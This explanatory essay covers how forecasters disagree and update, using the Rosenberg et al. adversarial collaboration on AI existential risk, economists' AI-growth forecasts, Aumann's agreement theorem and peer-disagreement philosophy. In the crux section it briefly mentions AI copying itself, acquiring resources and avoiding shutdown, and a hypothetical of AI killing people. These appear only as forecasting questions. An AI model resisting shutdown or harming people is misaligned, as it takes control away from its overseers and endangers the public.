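In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse that would keep the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

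The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in a 2022 tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10 percent. Over eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

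The groups were much closer on other questions. The last column divides the concerned group's odds by the sceptics' odds:

| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 208 |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 47 |
| Any of several severe harms from AI by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 6.5 |
| Any of those harms within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.6 |

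The severe harms were extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. Including the milder harms brought the odds much closer together, although the gap in percentage points grew from 20 to 27. Extending the period to 1,000 years reduced both measures. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics gave 12 percent to the following century and 20 percent to the eight centuries after that. (These are medians from separate questions, so they don't add up to the sceptics' total of 30 percent.)

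Many sceptics argued that killing every last person would be very hard. This explains part of the gap, but the second row of the table shows that a large disagreement remains even if two-fifths of humanity could survive.

The two groups also gave similar chances of powerful AI arriving by 2100, 90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the concerned group. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people, that AI would need advanced robotics to gain control of physical resources, and that societies would adopt AI slowly.

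Some of those 405 years may come from differences in how people interpret the question's wording. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, a reader asked whether AI would have displaced humans if people chose to follow advisers that represented their interests, or if people gradually turned into machines. Two people who expect the same future could answer differently. They can check for this by describing a few borderline cases and each saying which ones count as displacement.

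### Splitting a forecast into parts

Once two people agree on the question, they can compare the steps that lead to their answers. Suppose two economists forecast annual growth of 2.2 and 3.0 percent. Either pair of rows below could explain the difference:

| | Chance of rapid AI progress | Growth without it | Growth with it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A, first economist | 10% | 2% | 4% | 2.2% |
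| Pair A, second economist | 50% | 2% | 4% | 3.0% |
| Pair B, first economist | 20% | 2% | 3% | 2.2% |
| Pair B, second economist | 20% | 2% | 7% | 3.0% |

Pair A disagree only about whether AI will progress rapidly, so better measurements of AI could settle their argument. Those measurements wouldn't help Pair B, who disagree only about how rapid progress would affect the economy.

Karger and colleagues made this comparison for whole groups. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Each person gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and forecast how the economy would do in each case. Economists on average gave a 14 percent chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Their median forecast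 for annual economic growth up to 2030 was 2.5 percent overall. It was 2.0 percent with slow progress, 2.6 percent with moderate and 3.3 percent with rapid.

To find the source of the disagreement, they pooled the economists' forecasts and divided up the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. A standard result in statistics makes this possible:

**total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages**

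Each of these two terms then divides again, into each economist's own uncertainty and the differences between economists. For growth up to 2030, the shares were:

| | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

The 0.3 percent reflects disagreement about which scenario will happen, and the 16.1 percent reflects disagreement about growth within a given scenario. On this measure, 98 percent of the disagreement is about what happens to the economy at a given level of AI. By contrast, Cunningham concluded in 2025 that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve.

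The 0.3 percent is so small because most economists expected even rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. Moving from 6.7 to 20 percent changes a growth forecast by about 0.13 points. If they had expected rapid progress to bring growth of 20 percent a year, the same move would change the forecast by more than two points. The result might not hold among people who expect explosive growth.

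The calculation also treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario, so it counts any disagreement between those two as disagreement about economic effects. This probably doesn't reverse the result. The middle half of economists put the probability of slow progress between 17 and 60 percent, but growth differed by only 0.6 percentage points between slow and moderate progress, so moving across that range changes expected growth by about a quarter of a point.

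A more serious problem is that economists can disagree about growth for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an ageing population. Even assuming slow AI progress, the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 1.5 to 2.2 percent. Two people may also picture different machines when they read the same scenario. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this second problem but think it had little effect, because the economists who departed from the descriptions mostly made the same changes, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

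Over four-fifths of the variance comes from forecasters' own uncertainty, not from disagreement between them. Two economists with medians of 2.2 and 3.0 percent may both consider anything from 1 to 4 percent plausible, so they should compare their ranges before debating the 0.8-point difference.

Another way to analyze an argument is to separate its claims by type. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts the claims that guests made about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast into definitions, facts, causes and moral views. The guests disagreed mainly about causes and predictions, not morals. Evidence could in principle settle such disagreements, though for the largest risks it might come too late to be useful.

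### The arithmetic of a crux

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes instructions, written for language models, that people can also follow. A person following them lists four to eight smaller questions on which the main one depends, then considers whether reasonable forecasters would disagree about the answer to each. They write each question that forecasters would disagree about in neutral terms, with two answers that directly contradict each other.

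Whether a candidate is really a crux depends on three numbers: how likely the event is, the person's estimate if it happens, and their estimate if it doesn't. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent. An event with a 20 percent chance would raise this to 3.37 percent if it happened and lower it to 0.41 percent if it didn't. These average out to the current estimate, as they should:

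**0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% = 1%**

The event's likelihood ratio is about 3.5, so it is slightly weaker evidence than the job applicant's phone call. The log score is another way to measure its value. At 1 percent, the sceptic expects a score of −0.056 on the question of catastrophe. Knowing in advance whether the event will happen would improve this to −0.051, which is 9.5 percent of the way to a perfect score of zero. In the matching example for someone at 25 percent, the estimate falls to 6.2 percent if the event happens and rises to 29.7 percent if it doesn't. Knowing which will happen would move that person's expected score about 5 percent of the way to zero. Those were typical values for each participant's most informative question.

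Many questions that sound important have no value by this test. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a participant with the alias Eve, who put the chance of catastrophe at 3 percent. Eve put the chance of a cyberattack that killed or injured at least a hundred people before 2030 at 15 percent, but would have kept the catastrophe estimate at 3 percent whether or not the attack happened. Two people could argue about such an attack without affecting their disagreement about catastrophe.

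Progress in mathematics wasn't much of a crux either. In 2023 the concerned group gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the sceptics gave it 20 percent. Learning that AI had done so would have raised the median sceptic's estimate of existential risk only from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The mathematical results of 2026 are therefore unlikely to have brought the groups much closer on that risk.

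Someone with a very low estimate can't expect it to move far. If their estimate is 0.1 percent, they can't give more than a 10 percent chance that it will later be 1 percent or higher, because a 10 percent chance of reaching 1 percent already accounts for the whole 0.1 percent.

### Cruxes that close a gap

The answer to a question can matter a great deal to one person's forecast and still leave two people as far apart as before. Rosenberg and colleagues give an ideal example of a question that would resolve a disagreement. One person gives extinction from AI a 1 percent chance and another gives it 40 percent. Both think extinction is 90 percent likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. They differ because one gives such growth a 1 percent chance and the other gives it 44 percent. In 2030 they will know whether the growth happened, and they will almost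 agree about extinction.

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and found nothing close to this. The best one was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. For this question, the pair in the middle of the ranking were a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael:

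| | Chance of this finding | Catastrophe by 2100 | If METR finds it | If not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The two sides' estimates start 22.7 points apart. The finding would widen the gap to 30.3 points, and its absence would narrow it to 19.2. Combining their two probabilities gives the finding about a 22 percent chance, so they should expect a gap of 21.7 points, one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and get an expected reduction of about 5 percent.

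Most of this narrowing would come from Yael becoming less worried if the years passed without such a finding. The narrowing also depends on the two disagreeing about how likely the finding is. If both gave it the same chance, their expected gap would stay at 22.7 points, because each person's later estimates must average out to their present one. People looking for a crux should therefore choose something that both would consider important and that they predict differently.

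The answers to some questions would move people's estimates further apart. One question asked whether, by 2030, at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk. A concerned participant who put the risk at 30 percent would drop to 15 percent if the researchers did this and rise to about 34 percent if they didn't. A sceptic who put it at one in a billion wouldn't move either way. Since both participants thought the researchers were unlikely to halve their estimates, they should expect to end up further apart.

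### Why eight weeks of discussion changed so little

The evidence suggests that the two groups did not disagree because they misunderstood each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, and by the end each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other would have put them. Estimates moved only slightly, and little of that movement came from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

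In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they had not, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

Rosenberg and colleagues think the groups differed in worldview, including how much they trusted long theoretical arguments. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and thought humanity would die out only if many things went wrong. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and thought many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

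The choice of starting point alone can produce most of the gap between two estimates. If disaster requires four things to go wrong, each with a 30 percent chance, its probability is 0.8 percent, but if avoiding disaster requires four things to go right, each with a 90 percent chance, the probability of disaster is 34 percent. Both calculations assume the steps are independent, which is doubtful because a society that fails at one safety measure may well fail at the next. People who disagree in this way could each try the other's calculation and see which step's probability they find hardest to estimate.

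Differences in worldview fit what the participants wrote, but "worldview" is also a convenient label for whatever the other explanations leave out. The explanation would be more convincing if the same people split the same way on subjects other than AI, and there is a little evidence that they do. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to every cause of extinction, including nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. But the difference was much larger for AI, so general pessimism can't be the whole explanation.

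*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that pessimists may be more likely to become experts on catastrophe. Superforecasters who are too optimistic learn this when their short-term forecasts fail, but experts on catastrophe may never get such a correction. This is plausible, though a short-term record is weak evidence about the year 2100.

Social influence is another possible source of disagreement. For each group, the most informative question to be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's median would fall from 25 to 6 percent if the named safety researchers halved their estimates. The sceptics' median would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent if the typical superforecaster came to give extinction from AI at least a 5 percent chance. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would more likely take a change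 of mind among those they trust as a sign of important new evidence than simply follow their friends. Either way, such a crux does little to explain the disagreement, because it leaves open what the evidence would be.

The project has clear limits. It had only 22 participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed, and staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, recommended many of the concerned group. Participants considered each crux separately, so nobody knows how they would respond to several surprises at once. Their answers about hypothetical events were also unstable. In one hypothetical, AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two incidents by 2030. The concerned participants' median estimate of the probability of catastrophe after such incidents was 37 percent when they had about ten minutes to think, but 17 percent when they had about an hour. The second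 figure is lower than their estimate without any incidents.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, published in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025, is good evidence that careful discussion can leave a large disagreement almost intact, but much weaker evidence about why the disagreement persists.

### Agreeing under a stated condition

METR's 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, had more success with one part of a disagreement. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would speed up threefold before 2029. This meant two years bringing as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024, measured by the computing power that would otherwise have been needed. The experts' median estimate was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent.

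The researchers then asked everyone to assume that AI could outdo human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5 and 18 percent, so the gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5. This suggests that the superforecasters' figure had been lower mostly because they doubted AI would reach that level in time. Assuming success on day-long research tasks made little difference, because many participants already expected it by 2027.

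The same method failed for the effects on society. The researchers asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year. The experts' median was above 18 percent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. When the two groups assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, their estimates rose by similar proportions and the gap remained. The groups seem to have roughly agreed on how much an acceleration would matter but started from very different estimates.

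The study had 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by factors of thousands, so these medians could easily change in a larger study. The written explanations also suggest that the wording contributed to the disagreement. Most experts assumed that a threefold acceleration meant AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided about that. The two groups would have to agree on what the condition meant before looking for a deeper cause.

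## Deciding whether to move toward the other person's estimate

Suppose Nadia gives a new railway line a 60 percent chance of opening this year and Tom gives it 10 percent. They have checked that they mean the same line, the same deadline and the same thing by "opening". Now each has to decide whether the other's figure is a reason to change their own.

If two people start from the same prior and have all the same evidence, Bayes' rule gives them the same estimate, so when their estimates differ, at least one of them has made a mistake. Usually, though, each knows something the other doesn't. If one of them, Tom, estimates 10 percent, his estimate is evidence about what he knows, even if he never explains it.

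### Reaching agreement by exchanging estimates

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior and their estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if they have seen completely different evidence. Estimates are common knowledge when both people know them, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. Aumann thought that two people reach this state when they tell each other their estimates and trust each other.

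To prove this, suppose that everything that is common knowledge between Nadia and Tom leaves 100 equally likely scenarios. Tom's private evidence tells him which of several groups the actual scenario is in. Because his figure is common knowledge, it must be 10 percent whichever group that is. The line therefore opens in 10 percent of the scenarios in every group, or 10 of the 100. The same reasoning about Nadia's figure gives 60 of the 100. These counts contradict each other, so people with the same prior can't have common knowledge that one is at 10 percent and the other at 60.

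Two people can know each other's figures and still disagree. Aumann showed this with four equally likely possibilities, which we can picture as four cards. A dealer draws one, and cards 1 and 4 win a prize. Nadia learns only whether the card is in the low pair (1 or 2) or the high pair (3 or 4). Tom learns only whether it is card 4. Both know the rules, and the dealer has drawn card 1.

Nadia's estimate is 50 percent, since each pair contains one winning card. Tom's is 33 percent, since he knows only that the card is 1, 2 or 3. Each can work out the other's figure, yet they disagree. When Tom announces 33 percent, he publicly rules out card 4. Nadia already knew that and repeats 50 percent. If she had been looking at the high pair, she would have concluded that the card was 3 and said zero. So Tom can infer from her unchanged answer that the card is 1 or 2, and he moves to 50 percent.

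Tom adopted Nadia's figure rather than the midpoint of 42 because he was working out what she must have seen, not bargaining with her.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that two people who keep telling each other their estimates and revising them will always end up agreeing, if they share a prior and each could have observed only finitely many things. They also constructed cases in which the two repeat the same conflicting estimates for any chosen number of rounds and then suddenly agree.

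*Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) showed that almost any finite series of estimates could come from two perfectly rational people. In one example, the first person says 75 percent every time, while the second answers 25, then 25 again, then 75. So an observer can't conclude that someone is being unreasonable just because they keep the same estimate for a few rounds. The only exception is when one person says 0 or 100 percent. The other must then agree at once, because a rational person would say that only with the equivalent of a proof.

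Agreement also doesn't guarantee that people have used all their evidence. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on LessWrong gives the example of two people who each secretly roll a fair die and estimate the chance that the numbers match. Both say one in six whatever they rolled, so they learn nothing by exchanging estimates. If one of them says "I rolled a six", the other knows whether the numbers match. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare in theory, but the theory assumes that people can work out every observation that could have led to a given probability. Most people can't, so they do better to exchange reasons as well as estimates.

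### Does lasting disagreement show a fault?

People exchange estimates and go on disagreeing for years. Cowen and Hanson (2004) think this usually shows that something has gone wrong, as they argue in *Are Disagreements Honest?* In their example, John and Mary see a car speed away. John thinks it is six years old and Mary thinks it is three. If each regards the other as an honest observer, neither has a reason to favour an observation just because it was their own. If Mary has better eyesight, both of them should give her observation more weight.

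Their argument leads to a test anyone can apply. After Mary hears John's opinion and gives her own estimate, she should not be able to predict whether his next one will be higher or lower than hers. If she says three years and confidently expects him to answer with a higher number, then either she hasn't made full use of what he knows or she thinks he isn't making full use of what she knows. In most arguments, people can easily predict the direction of the reply.

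Cowen and Hanson blame disagreement on people's tendency to assume, without much evidence, that they reason better than others. In one survey they cite, 94 percent of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. People criticise this self-flattery in others, so Cowen and Hanson call disagreements that depend on it dishonest, even when nobody is lying.

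An experiment in *Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov, 2012) supports part of this diagnosis. Participants received enough information to reach agreement but continued to disagree. They discounted information when they had to infer it from other people's actions, but not when they received it directly. They seem to have been too sceptical of other people's ability to make decisions.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that people share a prior. The economist John Harsanyi had defended this assumption by arguing that only differences in information can justify differences in probability. Aumann acknowledged that his theorem might count against Harsanyi, because people who respect each other do disagree. But he didn't think this settled the matter, since they may also suspect each other of systematic biases.

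In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asked why economists let people differ in their preferences but not in their probabilities. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, quotes what Morris considered perhaps the most compelling argument against common priors, which is that they would make public disagreement impossible, yet people who seem perfectly rational often disagree publicly. One reply to Morris's comparison is that an outcome eventually shows which of two probabilities was closer, while no outcome shows whether someone was right to prefer tea to coffee. That is a reason to care about having a good prior, but it doesn't help people work out in advance which prior is good.

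Hanson (2006) argues that people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. Suppose Nadia is optimistic about railways because she grew up among engineers, and Tom is pessimistic because he grew up among commuters. If both accept that they could just as easily have had each other's childhoods, and that those childhoods have no connection with whether this line will open, it is hard to see why either should keep their own prior. Growing up among commuters may have taught Tom something about railways, but then he has evidence he could share with Nadia, and the disagreement no longer comes from their priors.

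Different priors also can't explain every kind of disagreement. Cowen and Hanson point out that Bayesians with different priors should expect to disagree from the start. If Nadia knew Tom's prior and evidence, she could calculate his estimate exactly. So if his 10 percent surprises her, she has learned something about his evidence or his reasoning, and she should find out what it is before attributing the gap to different priors.

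People can also share a prior and still disagree. Lederman shows that Aumann's proof relies on assumptions that Aumann's summary leaves out. For example, people must have common knowledge of exactly what their shared prior is and that each of them updates by Bayes' rule. Lederman constructs cases in which, if just one of these assumptions is relaxed, two people with the same prior and common knowledge of each other's estimates can still disagree.

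In *Ambiguous Language and Common Priors*, Halpern and Kets (2014) show that people can also disagree because they interpret the words used to describe evidence differently. In one example, a car's paint has a wavelength of 400, 403 or 405 nanometres, each equally likely. One observer calls only 403 "burgundy", while another also counts 405. After both learn that the car is burgundy, the first is certain that the wavelength is below 404, while the second puts the probability at 50 percent. In a more practical example, a central bank announces that the economy is "burgeoning" and listeners infer different numbers of new jobs.

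These loopholes can't justify a large gap between people who trust each other. Cowen and Hanson report that if each person assigns only a small probability to dishonesty or misunderstanding, their estimates can differ only by a correspondingly small amount. Someone who wants to stay 50 points away from Tom must therefore seriously doubt his reasoning, have a different prior, or understand the words differently. Any of these may be justified, but it helps to know which one applies.

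### Uniqueness and permissivism

Even after sharing all their evidence, Nadia might stay at 60 percent and Tom at 10. Philosophers disagree about whether both could then be rational. Those who accept uniqueness hold that a body of evidence supports exactly one rational probability for each claim, while those who accept permissivism hold that it can allow more than one.

Under uniqueness, at least one of them has not responded fully rationally to the evidence. *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* (2022) calls this consequence depressing for philosophy, where disputes over shared evidence are widespread. But uniqueness doesn't settle who is at fault. The right figure could be 10, 60 or 35 percent, or one that nobody has proposed.

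Permissivism holds that the same evidence can support more than one rational estimate, so two people who disagree may both be rational. Neither is rational, however, if the evidence supports only estimates from 20 to 40 percent and both of theirs fall outside that range. A permissivist can also criticise someone who double-counts a news report or ignores a base rate.

The philosopher Roger White argued in 2005 that permissivism makes beliefs arbitrary. A juror might think the trial evidence makes it equally rational to believe the defendant guilty or innocent. Instead of weighing the evidence, the juror could take a pill that produces one of these beliefs at random. This is obviously a terrible way to reach a verdict, but a permissivist has trouble explaining what the juror would gain by thinking through the evidence, because the evidence permits either belief.

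Thomas Kelly replies that people have two goals, to believe truths and to avoid errors, and can reasonably weigh them differently. A cautious person needs more evidence before believing something. This explains why one juror reaches a verdict while another suspends judgement, but not why one person estimates 10 percent and another 60. Under any proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe, however large the penalty for mistakes, so a more cautious forecaster has no reason to choose a different figure.

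*Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield, 2014) gives an answer that also applies to probabilities. People have different standards for weighing evidence, and each person thinks their own are most likely to lead to the truth. Someone who took the pill would have an even chance of acquiring a belief their standards reject, so they have good reason to refuse it. Schoenfield also thinks this answer removes some of the worry people feel when they learn that their opinions depend on where they grew up or went to school.

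Simpson (2017) argues in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection* that this reply doesn't solve the problem. The reply does leave a difficulty, because Tom trusts his standards as much as Nadia trusts hers. If she had acquired his, she would now be defending 10 percent just as confidently.

Matthew Kopec and Michael Titelbaum reply to White that two different ways of reasoning can both be reliable, whereas a random pill has no connection with the truth. Suppose two methods for answering yes-or-no questions are each right 90 percent of the time. They can disagree on up to one question in five, but either is still far more reliable than tossing a coin.

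That reply to the pill is convincing, but it justifies keeping a belief only until the person who holds it meets someone who uses the other method. When the two methods disagree on a question, exactly one is right, so if they have equally good records and nothing else distinguishes them, each has a 50 percent chance of being right. A permissivist can therefore accept that Nadia was rational to estimate 60 percent before she talked to Tom and still think she should move toward his estimate afterwards.

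*On "Epistemic Permissiveness"* reconstructs White's arguments and concludes that they fail. Schoenfield herself suggests, in *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, that on some views the two sides disagree about little more than words. Whether the evidence supports one figure or several matters less than it seems, at least for a forecaster. Nobody can look up the single supported figure if there is one, and the railway line will have only one outcome however many figures the evidence allows.

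### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers call two people peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In David Christensen's best-known example, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic each work out an equal share of a restaurant bill, including the tip. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident in their answers.

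Suppose each friend is right 95 percent of the time, their mistakes are independent, and, for simplicity, they give different answers whenever both are wrong. The chance that only the first is right is 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75 percent, and the chance that only the second is right is the same. The chance that both are wrong is 0.25 percent. Once they learn that they disagree, each friend's chance of being right falls from 95 percent to 4.75/9.75, or about 49 percent.

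Adam Elga turned this into a general rule. Before working on a problem, a person should estimate how likely they are to be right if they and the other person disagree, and keep to that estimate when they do disagree. Peers are equally likely to be right, so their answers should get equal weight. If Nadia gives Tom's 10 percent for the railway line and her own 60 percent an equal chance of being the figure the evidence supports, her new estimate is 35 percent.

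The rule doesn't require her to move halfway toward everyone's estimate. If one friend says that each person owes $450, more than the whole bill, the other can dismiss the answer, because an answer that wild is much more likely to come from a mistake. But she can't treat the disagreement itself as proof that the other person is unreliable. If she trusted Tom less merely because he said 10 percent, no disagreement could count against her own estimate.

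Kelly thinks giving both estimates equal weight ignores the evidence that the two people started with. Suppose that evidence supports an estimate of 20 percent. One person weighs it correctly and says 20, while the other misreads it and says 80. If both move to 50 percent, the first person has to abandon a correct estimate. Or suppose both misread the same evidence, and one says 70 percent and the other 90. Meeting at 80 wouldn't make that estimate reasonable.

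Kelly is right that two mistaken people don't become reasonable by compromising. But the person who weighed the evidence correctly usually can't tell that from their own confidence, since the other person feels just as sure. Telling the friends in the restaurant to trust the correct calculation wouldn't help, because they need a calculator to find out which one is correct. In a forecast, checking a source or redoing a step can serve the same purpose, and whoever passes the check then has a reason both people can see for giving their own estimate more weight.

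Another objection is that the equal-weight rule undermines itself, because able philosophers disagree about it. Suppose a supporter is 90 percent confident in the rule and meets an equally good critic who gives it 10 percent. Under the rule, the supporter should drop to 50 percent. Elga answered that a basic rule for weighing opinions has to exempt itself, because it can't coherently recommend both following it and giving it up. His critics suspect that this exemption serves only to save the rule from the objection.

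Someone who doubts the rule should still give other people's estimates some weight. The rule would move Nadia from 35 percent to 47.5 percent, halfway to Tom's 60. If she thinks the rule has a 50 percent chance of being right and would otherwise stay at 35, she can average 35 and 47.5 to get about 41 percent. She should therefore move about a quarter of the way to Tom's estimate.

### Two ways to average

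A person who gives both estimates equal weight still has to choose how to average them. The ordinary average of Tom's 10 percent and Nadia's 60 percent is 35 percent. The alternative is to average the log-odds, which are −9.5 decibans for Tom's estimate and +1.8 for Nadia's. That average is −3.9 decibans, or about 29 percent.

If one of the two figures is correct and each is equally likely to be the correct one, the rules of probability give the ordinary average. With several outcomes, the ordinary average also keeps the total at 100 percent. Suppose one person gives three candidates 80, 10 and 10 percent, and another gives them 10, 80 and 10. Ordinary averaging gives 45, 45 and 10. Averaging the log-odds for each candidate gives 40, 40 and 10, which add up to only 90, so someone has to scale them up to 100.

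Averaging log-odds has the advantage of being consistent with Bayes' rule. Suppose the railway company finishes its safety tests, and Nadia and Tom agree that this is four times as likely if the line will open this year:

| Method | Average first, then update | Update first, then average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 68% | 58% |
| Average of log-odds | 62% | 62% |

When two people take the ordinary average of their probabilities, the result depends on whether they do it before or after updating on a piece of news, although the information is the same. Averaging their log-odds instead gives the same result in either order.

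The choice of average matters most when one estimate is extreme. In the project by Rosenberg and colleagues on existential risk from AI, the concerned group's median was 20 percent and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. The ordinary average of the two is about 10 percent, while averaging their log-odds gives 1.7 percent. Replacing the sceptics' 0.12 percent with one in a billion would barely change the ordinary average, but it would lower the log-odds average to about 0.002 percent. A single estimate of zero would make the log-odds average zero, whatever everyone else thought.

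Whether to average the log-odds or the probabilities themselves depends on how much one trusts the more extreme estimate. If it comes from someone who has counted thousands of similar cases, averaging log-odds preserves information that the ordinary average would mostly lose. If it could easily be a mistake, the ordinary average gives better protection. When the estimates fall between about 20 and 80 percent, the two methods seldom differ enough to matter.

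Both methods always produce a figure between the two estimates, which can be a serious mistake. Suppose Nadia and Tom began with the same prior and then found separate, independent evidence. Each person's likelihood ratio is their current odds divided by the prior odds, and multiplying the prior odds by both ratios gives

**combined odds = Nadia's odds × Tom's odds / prior odds**

Their odds are 3:2 and 1:9, so the answer depends on where they started:

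| Shared prior | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14% |
| 30% | 28% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 5% | 76% |

In the last row, both have found evidence that the line will open. Tom's estimate has doubled from 5 to 10 percent, so Nadia should raise hers when she hears it, even though his is lower. If their priors differ, each can divide the other's current odds by the other's prior odds, then multiply their own current odds by the result. Asking "What would you have said before you looked into it?" is therefore very useful.

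### Unequal weights and shared sources

Some people's estimates deserve more weight than others'. If Nadia has forecast twenty railway openings with good scores and Tom has never forecast one, she could reasonably count her own estimate twice. The ordinary average is then 43 percent, and the average of the log-odds gives 39 percent. It is also reasonable to give more weight to someone who has read the contract when the other person has read only a headline, or to someone who has explained each step of the calculation.

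Confidence alone is a poor reason to favor one's own estimate, because people are often wrong when they feel sure. Believing that one is the better judge is also a poor reason, as the surveys of professors and sociologists suggest. Nadia can test her choice by imagining that she had read both forecasters' records and evidence without their names, and asking whether she would have given the same one more weight.

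Agreement needs as much care as disagreement. The LessWrong review describes a coin that is equally likely to favour heads or tails and lands on its favoured side 90 percent of the time. Someone tosses it twice. Two people each see one toss, both see heads, and both put the chance that the coin favours heads at 90 percent. What they should conclude from agreeing depends on which tosses they saw:

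| What they know | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Both saw the same toss | 90% |
| Each has an even chance of having seen either toss | 94% |
| They saw different tosses | 98.8% |

A second forecaster's estimate adds nothing if both forecasters saw the same coin toss or are repeating the same press release. If they have independent evidence, their agreement is a reason to adopt an estimate more extreme than either of theirs.

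Adding more people helps less than one might expect when they share sources. Statisticians measure this with the correlation between people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if everyone makes the same error. If n people are equally accurate and each pair has a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as the average of

**n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

independent people. With a correlation of 0.6, ten people are worth about 1.6 independent ones, and no crowd, however large, is worth more than 1.7. Forecasters with the same newsletters, friends and training can easily be that similar. One person with an unfamiliar source may then add more than another ten from the same circle.

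If Tom hears Nadia's 60 percent before choosing his own figure, he may start from hers without noticing. Their agreement will then look like two independent opinions, even though his depends largely on hers. Both should write down a figure before they talk.

A different mistake is to count the same person's estimate again in every conversation. Nadia moves from 60 to 35 percent after hearing Tom's 10. If he repeats 10 the next day without a new reason and she moves halfway again, she will be at 22.5, and after a few more days she will be close to his estimate. The usual sign of this mistake is a group ending up near the view of its most stubborn member. In the card game, Tom was right to learn from Nadia's repetition, but only because he could work out what she would have said if she had seen something else.

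### Ord's argument for broad timelines

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord applies this reasoning to the arrival of transformative AI. He argues that when experts go on disagreeing about a date, most people should spread their probability over a wide range of years. Someone with a narrow range has to assume that a peer who disagrees is very unlikely to see things more clearly, but between two peers the chance of that is one half. Ord adds that many of the experts have broad forecasts themselves, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for advocating short timelines. Ord's own median is 2038, and his 80 percent range runs from 3 to 100 years ahead.

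A second estimate that disagrees with the first can still justify a narrower range. Suppose two people measure something independently, each with a typical error of 10, and get 35 and 45. A gap of 10 is about what you would expect from errors of that size. The best combined estimate is 40, with a typical error of about 7.

AI forecasts seem different for two reasons. First, experts have had years to exchange their evidence, so the disagreement that remains probably comes from how they interpret it, and more of the same discussion won't remove it. Second, if two experts gave 2030 and 2050, each with a typical error of two years, the gap would be about seven times what those errors would normally produce. At least one of them would have to be badly overconfident, and an outsider who couldn't tell which should take both dates seriously. Ord's argument therefore depends heavily on the disagreement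 being "lasting", and would be much weaker for one that began last week.

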